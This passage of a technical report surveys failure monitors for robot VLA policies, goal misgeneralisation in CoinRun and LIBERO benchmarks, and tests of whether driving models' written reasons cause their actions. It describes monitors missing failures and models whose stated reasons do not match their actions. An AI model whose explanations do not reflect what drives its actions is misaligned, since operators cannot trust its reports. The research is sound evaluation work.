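and the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than 19 successes, *k* is larger than *n* for a 5% target, so the engineers have too little data to set a threshold.

SAFE's score is a running total that can only grow, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch an early failure would also raise false alarms towards the end of many long successful runs. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes over time. It calculates the average score of successful runs at each moment, μ<sub>t</sub>, and ranks other successful runs by how far their scores rise above that average. It uses the ranking to set a margin, *h<sub>t</sub>*, and the threshold is δ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + *h<sub>t</sub>*.

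The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. With any one set, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 10%. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that gave every run a random score would meet it while catching only 5% of failures.

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and then used them on new ones, where the guarantee, strictly speaking, doesn't apply.

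### When the surroundings change

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE under distribution shift by giving the robots cluttered tables, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine false-alarm targets, from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of failures that the monitor caught, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

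| | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real arm, SAFE scored lower than a monitor that raises an alarm on every run. Such a monitor would be useless and scores well here only because most of the runs failed, but the comparison suggests that SAFE missed many failures. The team had little real training data (44 ordinary runs for π0), which may explain part of the result.

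SAFECAST keeps SAFE's design but changes the data. The team adds distracting objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the policy again, and uses these runs to train the monitor and set the threshold. In simulation, changing both the scene and the instruction worked better than changing either alone. Scores rose in all four settings, although the score for π0 on the real arm stayed well below the constant alarm's. Someone also has to anticipate the changes, so if nobody thinks of low sun, the altered runs won't include it. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

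### What a monitor can measure

A failed run usually starts well, but SAFE's training treats every moment of it as a failure. Two later monitors also use the internal values, but try to find when the failure began. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without extra labels. Its training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It then treats the sharpest rise in score within the failed run as the start of the failure, and pushes later scores above earlier ones.

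Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. On new tasks with a real arm, their monitor reached 91% in one group of tasks and 97% in another, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. In simulation, it also beat a monitor that repeatedly queried a vision-language model about whether the run was failing. The vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per step, while their monitor took a thousandth of a second.

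In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) marked by hand the moment when each run went wrong, and trained their monitor on these marks for 15% of the runs on familiar tasks. They then scored the monitor on single moments of new tasks instead of whole runs. With π0, the ROC-AUC was 90.5, compared with 76.6 for the better version of SAFE. With OpenVLA there was no gain. The training also uses disagreement between successive plans, but OpenVLA plans only one action at a time.

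This disagreement can be a signal on its own. Most VLAs plan further ahead than they act, so each new plan overlaps with the unused part of the last one. Suppose the last plan put the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new one puts it at 30, 26 and 22. The average difference is 6 centimetres. Dividing this by the 8 centimetres the new plan covers gives 0.75, which suggests that the policy has changed course.

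*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines this measure of disagreement, smoothed over time because a single change of plan may be harmless, with the distance between the policy's current internal values and those it had on its training data. Neither measure requires examples of failure. In six real tasks, disagreement worked well when a failing robot made jerky movements, while distance was better at detecting a robot that kept retrying the same action. Using both added 1.3% to 2.2% to the computing time. The combination can still miss a policy that fails smoothly in a familiar scene, for instance by ignoring the instruction.

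A monitor can also estimate what fraction of the task is left. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate this fraction from the internal values of π0.5. If a task normally takes 40 seconds, 25% of it should remain after 30 seconds. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the robot is 35 percentage points behind. A large enough lag triggers the alarm.

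In simulation, with false alarms in 5% of successful runs, this monitor caught 64% of failures by the end of the run, compared with 77% and 72% for the two versions of SAFE. On average, it detected failures 60% of the way through a run, while the SAFE versions did so at 75% and 53%. On the real arm, its ROC-AUC (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.87 for stacking blocks but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the policy's internal values hardly change.

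All these signals describe the situation before the next movement, while *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the movement will lead to. The team first trains a network to estimate the risk of failure from camera images. A second network uses the current scene and the proposed actions to predict the first network's internal description of the scene after those actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. When the team gave the second network actions from a different run, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so its predictions depend on the proposed actions.

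They also ran several monitors on the same simulated runs. Each cell below gives the balanced accuracy, then the average percentage of a failed run that had elapsed at the first alarm. A missed failure counts as 100%. STAC is an older monitor that samples several plans at every step and measures how much they differ from the previous ones.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, internal values | STAC, disagreement | ReAP, consequences |
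|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 86.9%, at 37.8% | 57.8%, at 23.5% | 86.5%, at 39.5% |
| π0.5, eight RoboTwin tasks | 66.8%, at 60.5% | 55.4%, at 34.9% | 78.5%, at 30.6% |
| Fast-WAM, eight RoboTwin tasks | 55.9%, at 71.9% | 50.6%, at 26.9% | 77.9%, at 59.2% |

STAC raises alarms early, but they are of little use because it is hardly more accurate than guessing. ReAP does no better than SAFE with π0 but much better with the other two policies. On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy ranged from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates. Liu and colleagues only recorded these alarms and let the robot continue, so the results don't show whether acting on them would have helped.

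Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the monitors, and the scores for SAFE vary a lot between papers, so it is not yet clear which signal is best. The case for combining signals is stronger, because they miss different failures.

A warning 40% of the way through a run may come ten seconds before a collision or one second after it. Unlike the learned monitors, the Simplex switch guarantees a stopping distance, of six metres. Seligmann and colleagues say that robots working near people can't rely on such predictions alone for safety. Engineers could reasonably use both, with a simple switch to enforce physical limits and a learned monitor to detect dropped cups and missed grasps.

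### A robot that asks first

An alarm brings in a person once something seems to be going wrong, but a robot can also ask for help before it acts. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented KnowNo, a method for robots that choose their next step with a language model. The model lists several possible steps and gives each a probability. If more than one remains plausible, the robot asks a person to choose.

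Conformal prediction determines which options count as plausible. Suppose the engineers have 99 past situations in which they know the right step. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave the right step, and they take the 95th smallest result. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot picks it up without asking. The remaining options include the right one in at least 95% of new situations, again provided that the new situations resemble the old ones. The person still has to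 answer correctly, and the robot still has to carry out the step.

KnowNo needs a short list of options in words, which a VLA's motor commands don't provide. Sampling several movements from the VLA and asking a person whenever they differ would produce many pointless questions. Different movements can be equally good, as up and right are for the first move in the nine-cell Sokoban room. KnowNo therefore suits cases where the robot is unsure what a person wants, but detecting a missed grasp still requires a monitor.

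### Corrections as training data

When a person takes over, the robot can record the person's actions, and developers can train the policy on them. This extends DAgger, which trains a policy on an expert's corrections. An expert can't write down fifty motor commands for every second of a recording, so in later versions the expert takes over by remote control, gets the robot out of trouble and hands back control. Either the person or a monitor can trigger the takeover. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 partly on such takeovers.

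If a loader approaches a truck at a bad angle and the operator takes over, backs it up and lines it up again, the recording shows how to recover from a mistake. Demonstrations of flawless runs never show this. It matters most in long tasks, where uncorrected mistakes add up. A policy that copied the seconds before the takeover would learn the mistake, so developers have to leave those seconds out or label them as errors.

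Corrections cover only the failures that the operator or the monitor detects, so the new data will lack corrections for any kind of error that both miss. Retraining also changes the policy's internal values, so a monitor that uses them may need retraining too, and its threshold needs to be reset using new successful runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using each takeover to improve both the policy and its monitor, but they have not yet tried it.

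## Have these policies learned the task or a cue that goes with it?

Suppose a wheel loader learned its job from recordings in which the dump truck always stood beside the same yellow post. A policy that drives to the truck and a policy that drives to the post would both fill the truck every time. If the truck parked somewhere else, only the first would still work.

People who trust a record of performance are assuming that the loader learned the task. If it learned to drive to the post instead, 300 good trials beside the post are weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere on the site. A run-time monitor might not help either, because a loader that drives smoothly to the post in a familiar yard may never trigger an alarm. Advocates of readable symbols would prefer a plan that names the truck, and interpretability researchers would search the network for whatever the loader steers towards.

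### A coin at the end of the level

The clearest early case is an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained to play the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent received only the screen image. It started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generated many different levels so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising one route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

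They call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent that falls into the first pit has lost its skill, while the CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to reach the wrong place. Their formal definition compares two ways of accounting for the agent's path τ through a new level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here *R* ranges over possible goals, each written as a reward, and *d* ranges over policies not optimised for any goal. The weights η give the prior plausibility of each goal and policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is on average larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub>, which means that pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than aimless movement does.

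A success rate can hide the problem, because the agent often hits the coin by accident while moving right. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent had half learned to collect coins.

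More varied training made the failure much rarer, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese spread over larger and larger areas around that corner. The mice kept using the location as a cue until the area was quite large.

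Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which cue is the right one. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, so color and shape were equally good cues during training. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Moving the objects

LIBERO, the most popular test among robot researchers, has a similar problem. It is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, ten in each of four suites, on which many models score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions too small to notice. A high score therefore can't distinguish a policy that finds the bowl from one that reaches for where the bowl usually stands.

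In October 2025 they released a version that changes one aspect of a task at a time, with 50 runs per task. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, averaged over the four suites. The figures come from *Leap-VLA* by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), who added a model from the carmaker Leapmotor and trained it only on standard LIBERO.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Leap-VLA |
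|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 93.0 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97.3 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| Surroundings | 68.0 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 45.1 |
| Positions of objects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| The task itself | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.4 |

π0.5 coped best with new positions, and reached 38% in one suite. Zhou and colleagues also moved objects step by step. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 at roughly 0.4.

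The scores on new tasks make it unlikely that the policies have a good command of language, despite their high scores on reworded instructions. A policy that ignores the words will also do well when only the words change. In individual runs, the team replaced the instruction with "xxx" and the arm still made almost the same movement. When they removed the target bottle, the arm reached for its usual place and closed the gripper anyway.

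### Moving the camera

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The full benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. The table gives success rates (%) for two of the models and for a version of one of them without its wrist camera.

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
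| View of the main camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Objects on the table | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |

The paper's summary reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. This is true of π0, for example, but OpenVLA-OFT did better when either the camera view or the starting pose changed. Its wrist camera helps because moving the main camera doesn't change the close-up of the gripper. With the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

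The scores for objects look much better here than in LIBERO-PRO because the category combines two changes. Adding objects to the table made little difference to several models, including π0, but moving the target object sharply reduced success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than how to recognise it.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. A policy that located the bowl perfectly could still fail to grasp it in a new place if its training never included the arm movement needed to get there. The runs where the gripper closed on air are better evidence, because the arm went to the old position even though nothing was there.

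### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for the cause inside the network. They recorded a policy's internal values while it successfully did one task. Then they gave it a different scene and instruction, and replaced its internal values at every step with the recorded ones. This extends activation patching from a single output to a whole run. They reasoned that if the recorded values stood for something like "pick up the cup", the policy could use the new scene to do that, but if the values stood for a movement to a particular place, the arm would repeat its old path.

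To measure which task the arm followed, they compared each action after the injection, *a<sub>t</sub>*, with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{B})$$

The cosine is 1 if two actions point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. If an action's cosine is 0.9 with A and 0.2 with B, the difference is 0.7 and the action counts for A. The team left out near-ties, where the difference was at most 0.05 either way.

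| Model | Episodes | Followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Near-ties made up only 0.3% of the steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so the result for π0.5 is more reliable. As a control, the team injected random values of the same size into π0.5. The actions then matched task A 45.5% of the time over 200 episodes, about what chance would give, so the recorded values did more than disturb the network.

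The average results for GR00T and SmolVLA are close to chance, but the individual results vary widely. In SmolVLA, the arm followed task A 78.6% of the time when values were injected into the action expert, compared with 25.6% when they were injected into the vision-language part. In GR00T, the rate ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across suites. Grant and colleagues suggest that the injection has limited effect on SmolVLA because its action expert keeps taking input from the vision-language part between its other layers.

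They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When they injected values recorded while stacking blocks, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, even though the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, it handled the toy in 18 of 26 runs. Without injection, the arm never did the other task in 49 runs. They also reused the random noise from which the recorded movements had started, which makes the arm more likely to repeat those movements.

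Next they moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the values again. In all 50 runs the arm went to the object's old position, grasped once and let go. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise closed on nothing.

Without the injection, the same policy went to the object in its new place. So on this arm and over this distance, π0.5 took account of where the object was, and in these 50 runs the injection removed that ability.

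The place of the injection also matters. In π0.5, the team overwrote layers 16 and 17, at the very end of an 18-layer action expert, so hardly any of the network was left to make use of a new scene. By that point, even a policy that had located the cup perfectly would have turned its position into a movement, and would probably repeat that movement if someone copied the values. The 99.6% is good evidence that the last layers hold a specific movement rather than an idea of the task. It is much weaker evidence that the whole policy relies on remembered positions. LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects support that claim better.

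### Which words change the movement

Grant and colleagues also ran the models with an empty instruction. The effect depended on how much the scene revealed about the task. The objects on the table largely identify the task in the "object" suite but leave several tasks possible in the "goal" suite.

| Model and suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
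| OpenVLA-OFT, goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5, object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA, object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

Fei and colleagues had found the same for OpenVLA-OFT in the object suite. Their statement that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong as a general claim, since the version of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO failed in all 500 runs without an instruction. A version trained on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, hardly needed the instruction on easy tasks, succeeding 82% of the time without it and 85% with it. Even a model that needs the instruction may not understand it. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. A probe on its late layers identified the kind of instruction it had received with more than 99% accuracy, so the information was present but had little effect on the movement.

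Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), the opposite direction, an object that wasn't in the scene, or no text. Reversed directions and empty instructions changed the predicted actions most. Synonyms and general words had little effect, as they should. But naming an absent object also had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was almost the same as a synonym's. π0.5 responded more to changes of verb, and GR00T more to changes of noun.

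A model that responds to "left" and "right" is using at least part of the sentence. However, the study only compared each prediction with the original demonstration, and the robot never carried out the predictions. The study therefore shows that a word changes the predicted movement, but not whether the new movement is right.

Yang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why an object's absence has so little effect on the policy. The demonstrations all show successful runs, so the named object is always present during training and the policy never has to check for it. They made 240 extra training examples by pairing recordings with instructions that named something missing from the scene, and labelled them "don't move". Before training on these examples, the arm handled objects in essentially every run with such an instruction. Afterwards, it moved in about 41% of the video frames.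 When the model also learned to write a short description of the scene and a verdict on the instruction, that figure fell to 0%, and it still completed all 20 ordinary test runs.

The verdict was meant to stop the policy relying on a cue, but their first attempt at it also relied on one. All the examples of impossible instructions came from one group of scenes and all the possible ones from other groups, so the model learned to recognise the scene. It rejected every instruction for that group of scenes, including the ones it could have carried out. Adding possible instructions for the same scenes fixed this.

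### Signs that the skill is there

If a policy had only memorised movements, a small correction to its vision shouldn't help much when the camera moves. In December 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, found that it helps a great deal. They left π0.5 unchanged except for one adjustment to the features *F* that its vision encoder produces:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

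Each feature gets its own scaling γ and shift β, which stay the same for every image. If the new view makes one feature 0.2 too low in every image, a shift of 0.2 corrects it. With these roughly 4,000 numbers, the success rate at new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the encoder, with 4.7 million numbers, reached 90.8%.

The policy must therefore have already had most of what it needed. But the method requires a demonstration of every task from the new viewpoint, so it doesn't show that the policy would still work if a camera were knocked out of place during a shift. It also doesn't show what happens when the objects move.

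Scores on LIBERO-Plus had also risen by late 2026. A policy can score higher if it is trained on the benchmark's own altered scenes, but the test then no longer measures how it handles changes it hasn't met. The table marks which models had such training. The values are percentages, and those for OpenVLA-OFT come from the public leaderboard, whose figures differ slightly from the original paper's.

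| Model | Trained on altered scenes | New camera view | New starting pose | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| Leap-VLA | No | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| π0.5, in a 2026 rerun | No | 66.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 |
| OVOA-VLA | No | 75.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | Yes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 79.6 |

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), who also did the rerun of π0.5, introduced OVOA-VLA in *One View, One Action*. During training, the model has to predict each movement as it would look from every camera, as well as in the robot's own coordinates. Ten centimetres forward for the robot might be ten centimetres to the left as seen from one camera. This training makes it harder for the model to rely on a fixed link between a spot in the image and a command. In 60 runs on a real arm with the camera or starting pose changed, OVOA-VLA succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared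 with 28.3% for π0.5.

These gains don't carry over reliably from one change to another. Training on altered scenes greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT's results with new camera views but did not improve them with new starting poses. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern: a model trained only on standard LIBERO gained 8.2 points on camera views and 0.3 on starting poses. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% with new starting poses but 58.4% with rearranged objects. The size of the change also matters. The model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) fell from 90.5% at the mildest of five levels to 56.3% at the hardest.

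A policy with a high overall score on one benchmark may do much worse on a similar one. The model in *Beyond Which* (2026) scored 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. Small differences between scores from different papers also mean little, since *ΔWAM* reports 85.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, more than eight points above the rerun in the table.

The strongest evidence that policies can learn more than a cue comes from tests in real homes. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on mobile robots in homes that were not in its training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Performance in new homes improved as the team added more homes to the training data, and with about a hundred it came close to that of a version trained in the test rooms. A robot that had only memorized positions would be unlikely to do this, because the sink is in a different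 place in each home.

### Evidence that would settle it

π0.5 can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, yet after further training on LIBERO it mostly fails when someone rearranges a simulated table. The likeliest reason is that the homes varied and the LIBERO scenes barely did. In CoinRun, too, the agent followed the cue for as long as the cue never failed in training. Grant and colleagues found that a tenfold difference in the number of demonstrations didn't affect how easily recorded values took over, which suggests that more recordings of the same scenes won't help.

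Researchers could test this explanation by training copies of one pretrained model on equally large sets of demonstrations that differ only in how widely the objects' positions vary. If narrow data is the cause, copies trained on more varied positions should succeed more often when objects are moved, as happened in the maze. If success stays low even with widely varied positions, the models' design is the more likely cause.

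A better injection experiment would copy only the goal, early in the network, and let the rest of the network use the new scene. If the arm then found the object wherever it stood, the policy would have a usable representation of the task. Some evidence supports this. In four of five models, Grant and colleagues restored the right choice of goal when no instruction was given by editing the vision-language part. They also suggest, but haven't tried, shifting an entire simulated scene at once to show whether a movement depends on absolute position or on position relative to the surroundings.

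Tests of this kind need a baseline for success by chance. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it anyway. Engineers could get a similar baseline for a robot by erasing the target from the camera image and counting how often the arm still succeeds.

For a certifier, the most useful trials would be in unfamiliar rooms, with the target in an unusual spot and an instruction that names an object other than the one the scene suggests. If a policy did well in several hundred such trials, its record would be a reasonable guide to its performance in other rooms of that kind. A loader that passed its trials only when the truck was beside the yellow post should be approved only for yards where the truck parks beside such a post.

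## Do the explanations name what caused the action?

A faithful explanation names what caused the action. If a wheel loader steers by the yellow post but displays the message "driving to the truck", the message isn't faithful. An operator would have no reason to doubt it while the truck stands beside the post, because it would fit everything the loader does.

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the cause it names and checking whether the action changes too. For example, if an explanation names a truck as the reason a loader drove to a post, but the loader still drives there after someone moves the truck, the truck wasn't the cause. Some policies generate a written reason before they act, and researchers can rewrite that reason to find out whether the action depends on it.

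An easier but much weaker check is to compare the stated reason with the action. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), researchers degraded the camera images given to Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's driving model. Across eight disturbances, those that changed the stated reasons more often also moved the path further, with a correlation of 0.99. The new reasons may have moved the path, but the degraded images could equally have changed both directly. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent all the way to the answer and inserting contrary reasoning changes what follows.

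### Testing saliency maps

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues at Google published a test of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so the maps should have changed completely. Some methods did produce very different maps. But guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, still outlined the animal in the photograph, much as an edge-finding program would, which meant its maps showed what was in the picture more than what the network used.

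*Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested the conclusions people draw from maps. Its survey found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used maps as evidence, and only three came with a further experiment. One popular claim concerned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map is bright around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers used a version of the game in which they could set the position of every object. They mirrored the wall to move the tunnel to the other side, and in a second test they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The bright region did not follow the tunnel in either test.

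The original map may still have correctly shown which pixels mattered in that one frame, but inferring a general intention from it was a mistake.

In 2022 Tobias Huber and colleagues tested five kinds of map for Atari agents by randomizing the agents' weights. Maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the output layer, but a version that measured the effect on one particular action depended on them more. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that a map of random noise easily passes this test, so passing it proves little, although failing it is still a bad sign.

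### Rewriting a driving model's reasons

In October 2026 a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the written reasons of four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), each model first generated a reason for a scene. The team then edited the text and had the model plan its path again with the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

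- **Delete** removed the text.
- **Filler** replaced it with full stops and line breaks of the same length.
- **Swap** inserted the decision from a different scene.
- **Rewrite** had another language model change the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- **Negate** reversed the decision with a fixed template, so that a reason to stop for a pedestrian became a statement that the path was clear.

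A network may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The team therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If *a* is the path planned from the original reason and *D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a)$$

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the edit's effect is 0.6 metres.

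For comparison, the team blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of the blank-camera effect. The test used 799 recorded driving scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
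| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was removed than when its driving content was changed. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, so a false reason can push it off course. However, deleting its reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the model generally plans much the same path without one.

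Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. This depends partly on their comparison with blank cameras, which deprive the model of nearly everything it needs. For Alpamayo-1.5, 19.5% of the blank-camera effect is 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end of the path, about the width of a car. A fairer comparison would be with how far the path moves when the truck really is on the other side. The figures also measure distance but not direction, so they don't show whether a car with a rewritten reason to go right went further right.

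The team also edited the images to remove the object named in the model's reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. The new reasons no longer treated the object as present, which is good evidence that they respond to the scene. But the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

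### Text that works without its meaning

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, used a driving simulator to measure which way the stated reasons move the planned path in ORION and both versions of Alpamayo. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 false reasons on an empty road. A reason to brake for a car shortened the planned path over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting the braking reason as the car drove, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The meaning of the text therefore moves this model's path in the expected direction.

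ORION's text also affected the path, but not because of its meaning. The team took a reason that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it at every step on the empty road. This shortened the path at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. With the same words in random order, the figures were 81.4% and 0.43 metres. A string that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened the path at 90.4% of steps, by 0.85 metres.

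ORION would rank best of the three if judged only by how well its reasons matched its driving. Its stated intentions to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its actions 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the text still called for braking when the car had already slowed to a crawl. Nguyen and colleagues attribute ORION's high agreement to its text and its driving both responding to the same image.

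A reason that affects the driving can cause a crash if it is wrong. When the team falsely told Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four runs, and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time when a stationary car filled the lane. Without the false text, it stopped in every run. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, not on this simulator's images, so the team treats the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

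Written reasoning also has a partial effect on a simulated robot arm. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that generates text before each chunk of actions, on the ten tasks of LIBERO's "goal" suite.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Generated from that instruction | 11.5% |
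| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. But the rate remained 38 points below normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points the team had predicted before the test. The wrong instruction may still have affected the arm directly, or the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning may have caused some of the remaining failures.

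In the other three LIBERO suites, where the image shows more about the task, naming the wrong object in the reasoning lowered scores by only three to six points. As with the false message about a clear road, the text had more influence when the image gave less information about what to do.

### Left in words, right on the road

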